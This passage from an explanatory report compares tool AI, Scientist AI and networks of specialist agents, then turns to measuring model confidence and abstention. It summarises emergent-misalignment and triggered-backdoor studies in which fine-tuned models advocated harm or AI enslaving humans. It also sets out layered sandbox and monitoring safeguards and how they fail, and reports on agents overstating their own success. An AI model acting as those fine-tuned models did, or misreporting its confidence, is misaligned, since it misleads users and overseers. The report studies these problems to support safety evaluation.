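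He added that agents can also become more intelligent than tools. Choosing which document to read, which experiment to run or which calculation to continue is a kind of action, and a system that learns to choose well will learn more from the same resources.

Drexler's report partly answers this argument. He accepted that the need for quick reactions can push people to hand over tactical control in markets and on battlefields, but he thought the pressure was much weaker for strategic decisions, where speed matters less, more is at stake and people can evaluate advice before acting on it. An agent can also choose which documents to read and which calculations to run within a bounded task, so Branwen's point about intelligence applies even to agents without long-term goals.

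But some customers want something open-ended. An investor who wants to make as much money as possible with as little supervision as possible could use an agent with a broad goal, and a set of bounded services wouldn't fully replace it. Developers seem to expect plenty of this demand. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that could pursue goals across almost all human tasks.

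This supports Branwen's prediction that agents would replace tools. It is weaker evidence that generalists will replace specialists, because his argument is mainly about what a system may do without human approval. A self-driving car, for example, steers without a person approving each turn, but it is still a specialist.

### Aguirre's case for tool AI

If competition favours agents, people who want tools may need laws to protect them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes such laws. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable humans. He thinks this combination makes AGI dangerous because it could replace people altogether and they couldn't control it.

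Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that stay under human control and don't combine autonomy, generality and high capability. An auction-bidding bot has only autonomy, and a small language model has only generality. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre says managing them will take major effort.

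His legal proposal uses the same three properties. Developers of systems that have all three would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. They could avoid this by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Regulators would license systems in tiers, with tougher requirements for more capable ones. Aguirre would also cap the computation behind any model's output, starting at $10^{27}$ operations in total and $10^{20}$ per second. He calls total computation a very imperfect measure of capability, but regulators can at least quantify it.

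Being narrow is thus only one of several ways a system can qualify as a tool. A passive system that answers questions on every subject could qualify, and so could a self-driving car. A buyer who hears that a product is "tool AI" still has to ask which property it lacks.

Aguirre also describes how a system may acquire the missing property. Greatly increasing any one of the three tends to increase the others, and it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He would allow developers to combine tools into a larger system that is general and capable as a whole, provided that humans can follow and control it, because that control keeps it out of the dangerous category. For parts that act autonomously, he wants a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He admits that developers can currently prove such guarantees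 mathematically only for short programs and simple properties.

He accepts that tools can be dangerous, comparing a tool to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. His chapter on tool AI, *Engineering the future*, lists dangers that would remain without AGI, including help with chemical weapons, machines that impersonate people, widespread job losses and personalised manipulation. He thinks institutions can probably manage these while tools remain about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The case for tools is weaker if their abilities keep growing.

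### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues want to keep broad ability and remove agency. Their proposed Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to change anything. It would combine a world model, which produces theories that could explain the observed data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate how likely a given answer is.

Write $D$ for the data, $T$ for a theory, $X$ for a question and $Y$ for a possible answer. Ideally the system would compute

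$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

where $P(T \mid D)$ is the weight given to theory $T$ after seeing the data. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short to state.

Suppose two theories of how a new drug breaks down in the body fit the data equally well. One implies a 90% chance of a dangerous interaction and the other a 2% chance. With equal weights, the system would report $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 46\%$. A model trained in the usual way might settle on one theory and report 2%. (These figures are invented.)

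Under this scheme, every question has one correct probability, given the data and the way of weighing theories, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues hope to eliminate goals this way. The system's permissions are also narrow, because its only action is to output a probability, but its abilities can be as broad as science.

The plan is hard to carry out. A real system can't add up every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum, and its errors could allow unwanted behaviour. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields. As a short-term step, they proposed fine-tuning an existing frontier model to estimate the risk of other systems' actions, though this gives weaker assurances than training the new kind of system from scratch.

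Users could also build an agent from a Scientist AI. A simple program could ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The combined system would pursue the goal even though the model itself has none. Someone could also misuse the model without building an agent, by asking it for help designing a bioweapon.

Bengio and colleagues propose that another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the estimated chance of harm is too high. They say the checker must be at least as capable as the system it checks, and that laws and treaties are also needed. Such a check protects people only if users can't remove it.

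The three proposals restrict different things:

| Proposal | Ability | Permissions | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | May be broad | Limited to the service | End with the task |
| Tool AI | Narrow or weak in some tools, broad in others | Limited by human control or guarantees | Set by people |
| Scientist AI | Broad | Only reports probabilities | None |

### General ability from a network of specialists

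Drexler hoped that many bounded services could supply general ability without a general agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat a similar arrangement as a danger. They argue that general ability may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent is general. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

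One example is a financial report that an orchestrator assembles from the work of three other agents. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue and profit figures, and the third writes and runs code to analyse the trends. None of the four could have produced the report alone. A network with enough agents doing enough kinds of job might be able to do nearly anything a person can.

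Besides a variety of skills, this requires that agents be able to find one another and exchange work, which shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make easier. Setting up these connections must also take few resources, or the network will stay too sparse. A central orchestrator would help but may not be necessary, since agents could buy skills from each other directly.

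Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. People might not notice at first, because developers test agents one at a time. The researchers suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can, across a wide enough range of subjects. Stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information would be another warning sign.

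The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure any network approaching general ability. The financial report shows only that specialists can combine to do one job. The economic argument is also uncertain. Tomašev and colleagues expect people to buy cheap specialists because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks, but a cheap general model might do most jobs alone, and general ability would then appear in a single system.

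The network that specialists form affects their safety even if it never becomes fully general. Each agent can have narrow abilities and permissions while the network as a whole has broader ones. For example, an agent that can read patient records but not send messages can't leak the records on its own, but they could leak if it can pass them to an agent that sends messages.

Tomašev and colleagues propose safeguards in four layers. The main one is the design of the market in which agents trade work:

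- Agents would operate in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where every connection to the outside passes through a monitored gate.
- Barriers inside the sandbox would, for example, stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that retrieves data.
- Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and would put up a deposit that it loses if it behaves maliciously.
- Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity suddenly surged.

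The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resisting malicious instructions and stopping when told to. In the third, human overseers and monitoring software look for new kinds of failure, partly with hidden thresholds so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. The last layer is outside rules, including insurance, limits on how much power one group of agents may gather, and laws on who is liable when many agents contribute to a harm.

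The researchers accept that no layer is enough alone, and they rely on the layers failing in largely unrelated ways. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, one event in 10,000 gets past them all, but if they all miss the same events, one in ten does. The layers could share weaknesses because many agents, and some of the AI systems that monitor them, could be built on the same model.

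The paper also discusses drawbacks of these measures. A sealed sandbox is safer but less useful, because agents create value by affecting the outside world. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with millions of transactions. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors may undercut it. Whoever controls the central infrastructure could misuse it. Many of the proposed measures don't yet exist in practical form.

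Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in networks, similar to the one Drexler describes. Overseers can record and restrict messages between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside a single large model. This advantage exists only where someone controls the connections, and agents that meet on the open internet may have no overseer.

### Danger inside the field

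Keeping a system within one field gives little protection if the field itself is dangerous. Biological design tools, for example, propose proteins or genetic sequences with chosen properties. They can help researchers design medicines and vaccines, but similar abilities could help someone design a toxin or alter a virus, even if the tool has no goals and is only permitted to print a sequence.

A small change may be enough to make a narrow system dangerous. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a program their company used to design drug molecules. The program normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic. They changed it to reward predicted toxicity, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't synthesise any of the molecules, so the experiment didn't test whether the new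 ones would be toxic or how hard they would be to produce.

Aguirre makes an exception to his own scheme for this reason. He says an expert virology system should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive. Narrowness helps prevent loss of control, because a protein-design system can't plan an escape. The risk of misuse depends instead on which field the system covers, how good it is and who can use it.

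### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Many products sold as specialists are general models with extra training, which seldom removes their general abilities. A medical assistant made by fine-tuning may still be able to write code, imitate a lawyer or draft a persuasive letter, so its specialist label describes only what the developer fine-tuned it for. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers can narrow a system's ability by training it on a limited dataset, or by training a smaller model to copy a generalist on a chosen task (distillation).

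Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the field it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned general models on the single task of writing code with security flaws. In the training examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied a flawed program without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming.

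The team published a later version in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 0% of the time before fine-tuning and about 20% afterwards. Some answers recommended violence or other harm. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment and also found it in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

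A control experiment suggests that insecure code alone doesn't cause the broad misalignment. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misalignment didn't appear. The model still learned to write insecure code, but in a setting where that was helpful. One interpretation is that the original examples taught the model to behave like someone who deceives users, and that this carried over to other subjects. Betley and colleagues say many aspects of the mechanism remain unresolved.

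The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, and again found broad misalignment. If a clinic's training data contained enough dangerous advice, its assistant could become worse in ways that a test of medical knowledge would miss.

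These results don't show that specialising normally makes a model malicious. The researchers chose harmful examples, whereas a responsible developer would try to exclude them. The 20% figure comes from specially selected questions, so it isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies between questions. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. If this holds for other models, testers could use it to choose better questions.

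Developers may also be able to limit the spread. Some researchers have added a penalty during fine-tuning that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. A narrow training set doesn't guarantee a narrow change, so buyers should ask the developer to test for changes outside the area the model was fine-tuned on.

### Checking a claim that a system is safe because it is narrow

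When a developer claims that a system is safer because it is narrow, evaluators should first ask what the developer means by "narrow" and which danger it is supposed to prevent. Narrow permissions could stop the drug-interaction specialist from altering prescriptions, but not from wrongly calling a combination safe. Evaluators should ask about misuse of a biological design tool even if the tool plainly has no goals.

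Each meaning needs its own test. To test ability, examiners should give the system difficult tasks outside its field and try hard to get good answers, since a refusal doesn't show that the system lacks the skill. If outsiders can obtain the model's parameters, examiners should also fine-tune it on those tasks, because a little training may restore a skill that seemed absent.

Evaluators should test permissions by trying to make the system do things it isn't supposed to do, and they should find out what enforces the limits. An instruction such as "never change a prescription" works only if the model obeys it, whereas an account with no write access to the prescription database prevents the change even if the model attempts it.

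Goals are the hardest to test, because nobody can observe them directly. Examiners can compare the specialist's answers to open-ended questions with those of the model it came from, and watch how it behaves on long tasks. Refusal tests alone aren't enough, since models with emergent misalignment can still refuse harmful requests.

Even a long run of good answers gives limited assurance. If a system gives no bad answers to 300 independent questions, its true rate of bad answers on similar questions could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ questions). The result may not apply at all to different questions. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so testers who didn't know it would have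 seen nothing wrong.

Finally, the judge should repeat the tests on the system as the clinic will connect it. Suppose the specialist can only display "safe" or "unsafe", but the clinic's software automatically cancels any prescription marked "unsafe". The specialist can now stop a patient's treatment, although nobody changed its permissions. If a general agent can also query the specialist thousands of times and act on the answers, the specialist helps that agent pursue whatever goal it has. The judge should trace where each output goes and what it can trigger, and repeat this whenever someone adds a connection.

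## Measuring where a system's competence ends

A clinic that has both a drug-interaction specialist and a general assistant needs to know how likely each one is to answer a given question correctly. The question's subject is only a rough guide. In the running example, the specialist correctly answers 92% of drug-interaction questions and half of all others, so it is sometimes wrong inside its field and often right outside it. The clinic therefore needs a confidence signal, a number for each answer that is higher when the answer is more likely to be right.

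### Calibration and discrimination

If a system is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a system departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\bigr|$$

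Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of answers in that bin that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average confidence across all answers in that bin.

Suppose the specialist states 92% confidence in every answer. It is right on 92% of the 300 drug-interaction questions, which makes its calibration error zero. On all 1,000 questions it is right only 62.6% of the time, and the error is 29.4 points. Calibration error depends on the questions used to test the system, so a vendor who tests only inside the specialist's field can truthfully report an error of zero.

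Now suppose the generalist always states 83.5% confidence. It gets 835 of the 1,000 questions right, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But its confidence is the same on the 165 questions it gets wrong as on the rest, so no one can use it to decide which questions to hand off.

The generalist lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

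The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average of $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a system that always states 50% scores 0.25.

| System and stated confidence | Questions | ECE (points) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, always 92% | 300 on drugs | 0 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
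| Specialist, always 92% | All 1,000 | 29.4 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Generalist, always 83.5% | All 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Specialist, 92% on drugs and 50% elsewhere | All 1,000 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The confidence of the specialist in the last row depends only on whether a question is in its field. This gives it perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.69 over all the questions. Within drug interactions its AUROC is 0.5, because it assigns the same 92% confidence to its 24 wrong answers as to its 276 right ones. A respectable AUROC on a mixed test may therefore show only that the system can tell one topic from another.

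Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If answers stated with 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, the clinic can relabel them as 70%. But if the system gives every answer a confidence of 83.5%, relabelling can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Ignorance and ambiguity

A system may have low confidence because it doesn't know an answer that another system might know, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. Or the uncertainty may lie in the question itself, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a patient asks whether "my new tablet" is safe with her blood thinner, no specialist can tell which tablet she means, though she can. If experts looking at the same evidence disagree about a treatment, a more capable system can report the disagreement but can't settle it.

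*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits a weak model's expected loss into two parts. The irreducible part is the loss that even a perfect "oracle" would incur, and the reducible part is the rest. Calling the oracle removes only the reducible part.

Take two questions on which the weak model has the same expected loss of 0.35, and suppose that calling the oracle costs 0.10 and declining to answer costs 0.25. (These figures are invented.)

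| | Irreducible loss | Reducible loss | Cost of answering | Cost of calling the oracle | Cost of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Question B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The best choice is to pass on question A and decline question B. A signal that measures only total uncertainty would treat them alike.

Peale and colleagues need several people to label each item independently to separate ambiguity in the items from the model's own shortcomings. For example, a model may give a 50% chance of "yes" on every item in a group. If the labellers split evenly on each item, the items are ambiguous. If they unanimously say "yes" to half the items and "no" to the other half, each item has a clear answer that the model fails to predict. The method groups items by the model's prediction and confidence, records how the human labels vary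 within each group, and uses that record for new items.

On synthetic data, this method clearly beat passing on questions according to total uncertainty. On three real datasets (one of images and two of sentence pairs), it made little difference once the weak model was calibrated, because the two kinds of uncertainty mostly rose and fell together. Most of its advantage over uncalibrated models came from correcting their calibration. The method also assumes that the oracle is better than the weak model everywhere, but between a specialist and a generalist, neither is better everywhere. A clinic should therefore fix its model's calibration before paying several doctors to label every question, though it still needs a way to spot questions with missing details.

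### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, and these probabilities are the confidence signal that takes the least computation to obtain. For a multiple-choice question, a program reads the probability of the chosen letter. For a written answer, it can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, or average their logarithms so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long.

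Much of the later work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the options were labelled with letters, and calibration generally improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" markedly reduced both accuracy and calibration.

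*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why the first stage of training tends to produce calibrated probabilities. That stage penalises a model more heavily when it gives the real text a lower probability. If the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error.

Later training stages reward preferred or correct answers instead, and this can undo the calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and visibly less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found the same problem in a model trained on human feedback, but largely fixed it on three tests by adjusting the temperature, a single number that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities together.

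Training on a specialist field can also cause overconfidence. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared a general Llama model of 8 billion parameters with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medicine. The general model chose the right definition of a medical term 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. On identifying whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%. On both tasks, the medical model was right less often than its high confidence implied.

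The medical model's errors were also lopsided. It was wrong about jargon in 368 cases where the general model was right, and in 367 of those it had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet", as jargon. A specialist with this bias would take on questions outside its field. But the comparison covers only one pair of small models, and it can't separate the effect of medical text from other features of UltraMedical's training.

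Token probabilities are also a weak measure for written answers because they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may assign a high probability to a drug interaction but split it between "raises the risk of bleeding" and "makes bleeding more likely", which lowers the probability of each phrase.

One remedy is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues called this probability P(True). Answers that their largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The method worked better on short answers when the prompt also included several alternative answers the model had generated. The probabilities were well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples, and models were worse at judging their own answers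 than those of smaller models.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the system to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any product, even if its probabilities aren't available to users. But the system generates the percentage like any other text, and ordinary training does little to make it match how often the system succeeds.

Studies of recent models agree that models' estimates of their own success are usually too high. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All were overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Some models lowered their estimates and made better decisions after seeing their own failures, but others didn't.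 The models' choices about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor decisions came from the estimates.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Predictions before the work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews after it, even though a reviewer has more information, but the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration. A clinic could similarly ask its assistant what might be wrong with a draft answer before asking how confident it is in the answer.

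Larger models may be less overconfident without being better at telling their successes from their failures. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured the gap between predicted and actual success on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a computer. The gap was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and 22 and 38 points for two models with 9 billion parameters. On a harder set of tasks, all three gaps grew by two or three points. Barkan measured how well models could tell their successes from their failures, and found that newer and larger models generally did no better, though Anthropic's Claude models were an exception.

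Agents may also be much better at judging which tasks are hard than at judging whether an attempt is failing. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. In the first few steps, the AUROC for telling tasks the agent would complete from tasks it wouldn't was about 0.83 for both models. For telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, it was 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.46 for the larger, based on only about 20 tasks each. Over all steps, assuming that longer-running attempts were less likely to succeed predicted the outcome better than the agents' own confidence did.

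It is also unclear whether any of this reflects a system's knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on tests that included capability and the tendency to flatter users. Frontier models showed no statistically detectable advantage over small ones, and their predictions fitted small models' behaviour about as well as their own. They seemed to be predicting how AI assistants behave in general. Kadavath and colleagues had raised this possibility four years earlier, but when they compared two models trained on different text, each was somewhat better at predicting what it knew than what the other knew.

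A generalist's confidence is most useful for deciding when to defer if it falls on questions that are hard for the generalist in particular. If a question is hard for every system, low confidence is accurate but gives no reason to ask the specialist.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another signal is whether the system gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If the answers keep changing, the system is probably guessing. The simplest version measures confidence as the share of answers that match the most common one.

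Semantic entropy improves on this in two ways. It groups answers by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same claim count as one answer, and it uses the sizes of all the groups rather than only the largest. If group $c$ contains a share $q_c$ of the answers, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives a case in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters had to choose the best ending for a passage. Asked once, it chose D, with a token entropy of zero, which looks like complete certainty. Asked five times, it gave D, A, B, D and C. That makes one group with a share of 0.4 and three with a share of 0.2:

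$$H = -0.4\log_2 0.4 - 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.529 + 1.393 = 1.922 \text{ bits}$$

Entropy ranges from 0 bits when all five answers match to 2.32 bits when all five differ. The result here was above Mudgal's cut-off of 1.343, so the question went to a larger model, which correctly chose B. If the five answers had been D, D, A, A and B, the most common answer's share would still have been 0.4, but the entropy would have been only 1.52 bits because the answers would have been split mainly between two options.

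Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method on written answers. For each question they generated ten answers, and another language model checked whether pairs of answers implied each other. Answers that did so in both directions went into the same group. The tests combined six models with five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. Average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was:

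| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Token entropy, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier reading the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The method catches answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct one, a protein variant called KRAS G12C, and sometimes the similar G12D. The method misses errors that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training text. It can also raise false alarms. In one case, the grouping step separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although either would have answered the question.

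Mudgal's results show that the usefulness of entropy depends heavily on the model. He tested seven pairs of small and larger models on five sets of questions, giving 35 comparisons. In 32 of them, average token entropy was close to zero, so it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Using semantic entropy to decide which questions to pass to the larger model gave the best accuracy in 13 comparisons. Using the small model alone was best in 11, and one of three other methods was best in the remaining 11. Semantic entropy never worked with one Gemma model, because the model gave the same wrong answers repeatedly.

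These results are weak evidence about the signal itself. Each comparison used only 20 to 50 questions. Some small models scored far below chance alone, including 0% on questions with two options, so part of the gain may have come from the larger model giving its answer in the expected form. The gain also depended heavily on the choice of larger model, with the same small model gaining 26 points on average when paired with one and 3 points with another. Mudgal didn't compare his method with sending the same number of randomly chosen questions to the larger model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right questions.

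Repeated sampling also uses many more tokens. Semantic routing typically used about 640 tokens a question, compared with 2–120 for a single answer from the small model.

### Probes of internal activations

A language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token, can contain information about uncertainty that its answer leaves out. A probe is a small classifier that tries to extract this information. Researchers record the activations as the model processes questions with known answers, then train the probe to predict from those activations whether the model answered correctly. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internals, which many commercial products don't provide.

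Kadavath and colleagues trained a more elaborate version, in which they added an output to the model and adjusted the whole network. Before the model answered a question, the new output estimated P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer (IK stands for "I know"). For training targets, they generated 30 answers to each question and counted how many were right. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither version's training data included GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

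| Test questions | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia was very good at ranking arithmetic questions by difficulty, but its probabilities were badly off, as measured by the Brier score. On story completion it gave low probabilities to everything and did worse than always stating 50%. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their simpler probe, whose performance dropped further when the questions differed from those it was trained on. This weakness makes it harder to measure where competence ends, because that is where questions begin to differ from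 the familiar ones.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

An unfamiliar-input detector uses only the question, not the answer. A typical one turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then measures the distance from a new question to the nearest questions in the specialist's training set. The clinic might set the threshold at a distance that only 5% of ordinary drug-interaction questions exceed.

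Such a detector can catch a question about a rash when it reaches the drug specialist by mistake. But it measures how closely a question resembles those the specialist has seen, not whether the specialist will answer correctly. It may reject an easy question because the patient used slang, or accept a question about a pair of drugs the specialist has never seen together because it looks like thousands of others.

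Kalai and colleagues show how serious the second problem can be for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated model that has only been through its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even though every birthday question looks familiar. Drug interactions do follow some patterns, so this bound doesn't apply directly, but a rare pair of drugs can still be a gap in the model's knowledge that can't be detected from the wording of the question.

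Some specialist systems have limits that don't need to be estimated. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never invent an answer if it used only a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Similarly, if a drug checker only looks up pairs of drugs in a database, anyone can see what it covers by reading the database. It may be wrong where the database is wrong, but it can always check whether a pair is listed.

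### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses any of these signals to produce a set of answers, rather than one answer with a percentage. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose the specialist gives a probability to each of four interaction grades (none, minor, moderate and severe) for every drug pair. The clinic first collects 99 pairs whose correct grade it knows. For each pair, it computes a score equal to 1 minus the probability the specialist gave to the correct grade, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The clinic uses the 90th-lowest score as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the answer set for a new pair contains every grade to which the specialist gives a probability of at least 15%.

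With $n$ known examples and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the set $C(X)$ for a new question $X$ with correct answer $Y$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

If the new pair comes from the same source as the 99 known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct grade. This holds however bad the specialist's probabilities are, but poor probabilities make the sets larger. If a set contains all four grades, the clinic can see that the specialist has nothing useful to offer.

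The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the known examples and the new question were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if the clinic collects its examples from adult wards and then opens a children's ward, or if a new class of drugs comes into use. The guarantee is therefore weakest when questions start to fall outside the field.

The 90% figure is also an average over all questions. If 80% of the pairs involve common drugs and the sets are right for 95% of those pairs, the sets could be right for only 70% of the other pairs and still reach 90% overall. A clinic that cares about the rarer drugs needs separate examples with known answers for them.

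### Why systems answer when they should abstain

A good internal signal doesn't help if the system answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute this guessing to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who train and select models for their test scores favour models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

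They propose that each test should state a confidence target $t$ in its instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A system with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points if it answers, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. On a drug question where the specialist is 92% likely to be right, answering is worth $0.92 - 0.08 \times 9 = 0.20$ points. For the generalist, at 80%, it is worth $0.80 - 0.20 \times 9 = -1.00$, so it should abstain.

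*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) measured how often models abstain when they should. It uses 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for example because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or a detail is missing. In one, a person asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A model got credit for an answer such as "I don't know", a request for the missing detail or an explanation of what was wrong with the question.

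Correct abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. Letting them reason at greater length raised their accuracy but usually didn't help them abstain, and sometimes made it worse. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

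One comparison supports Kalai and colleagues' explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open family of models, after each stage of its training. Abstention improved in most scenarios while the models learned from example replies and human preferences, then fell after a stage that rewarded only verifiably correct results.

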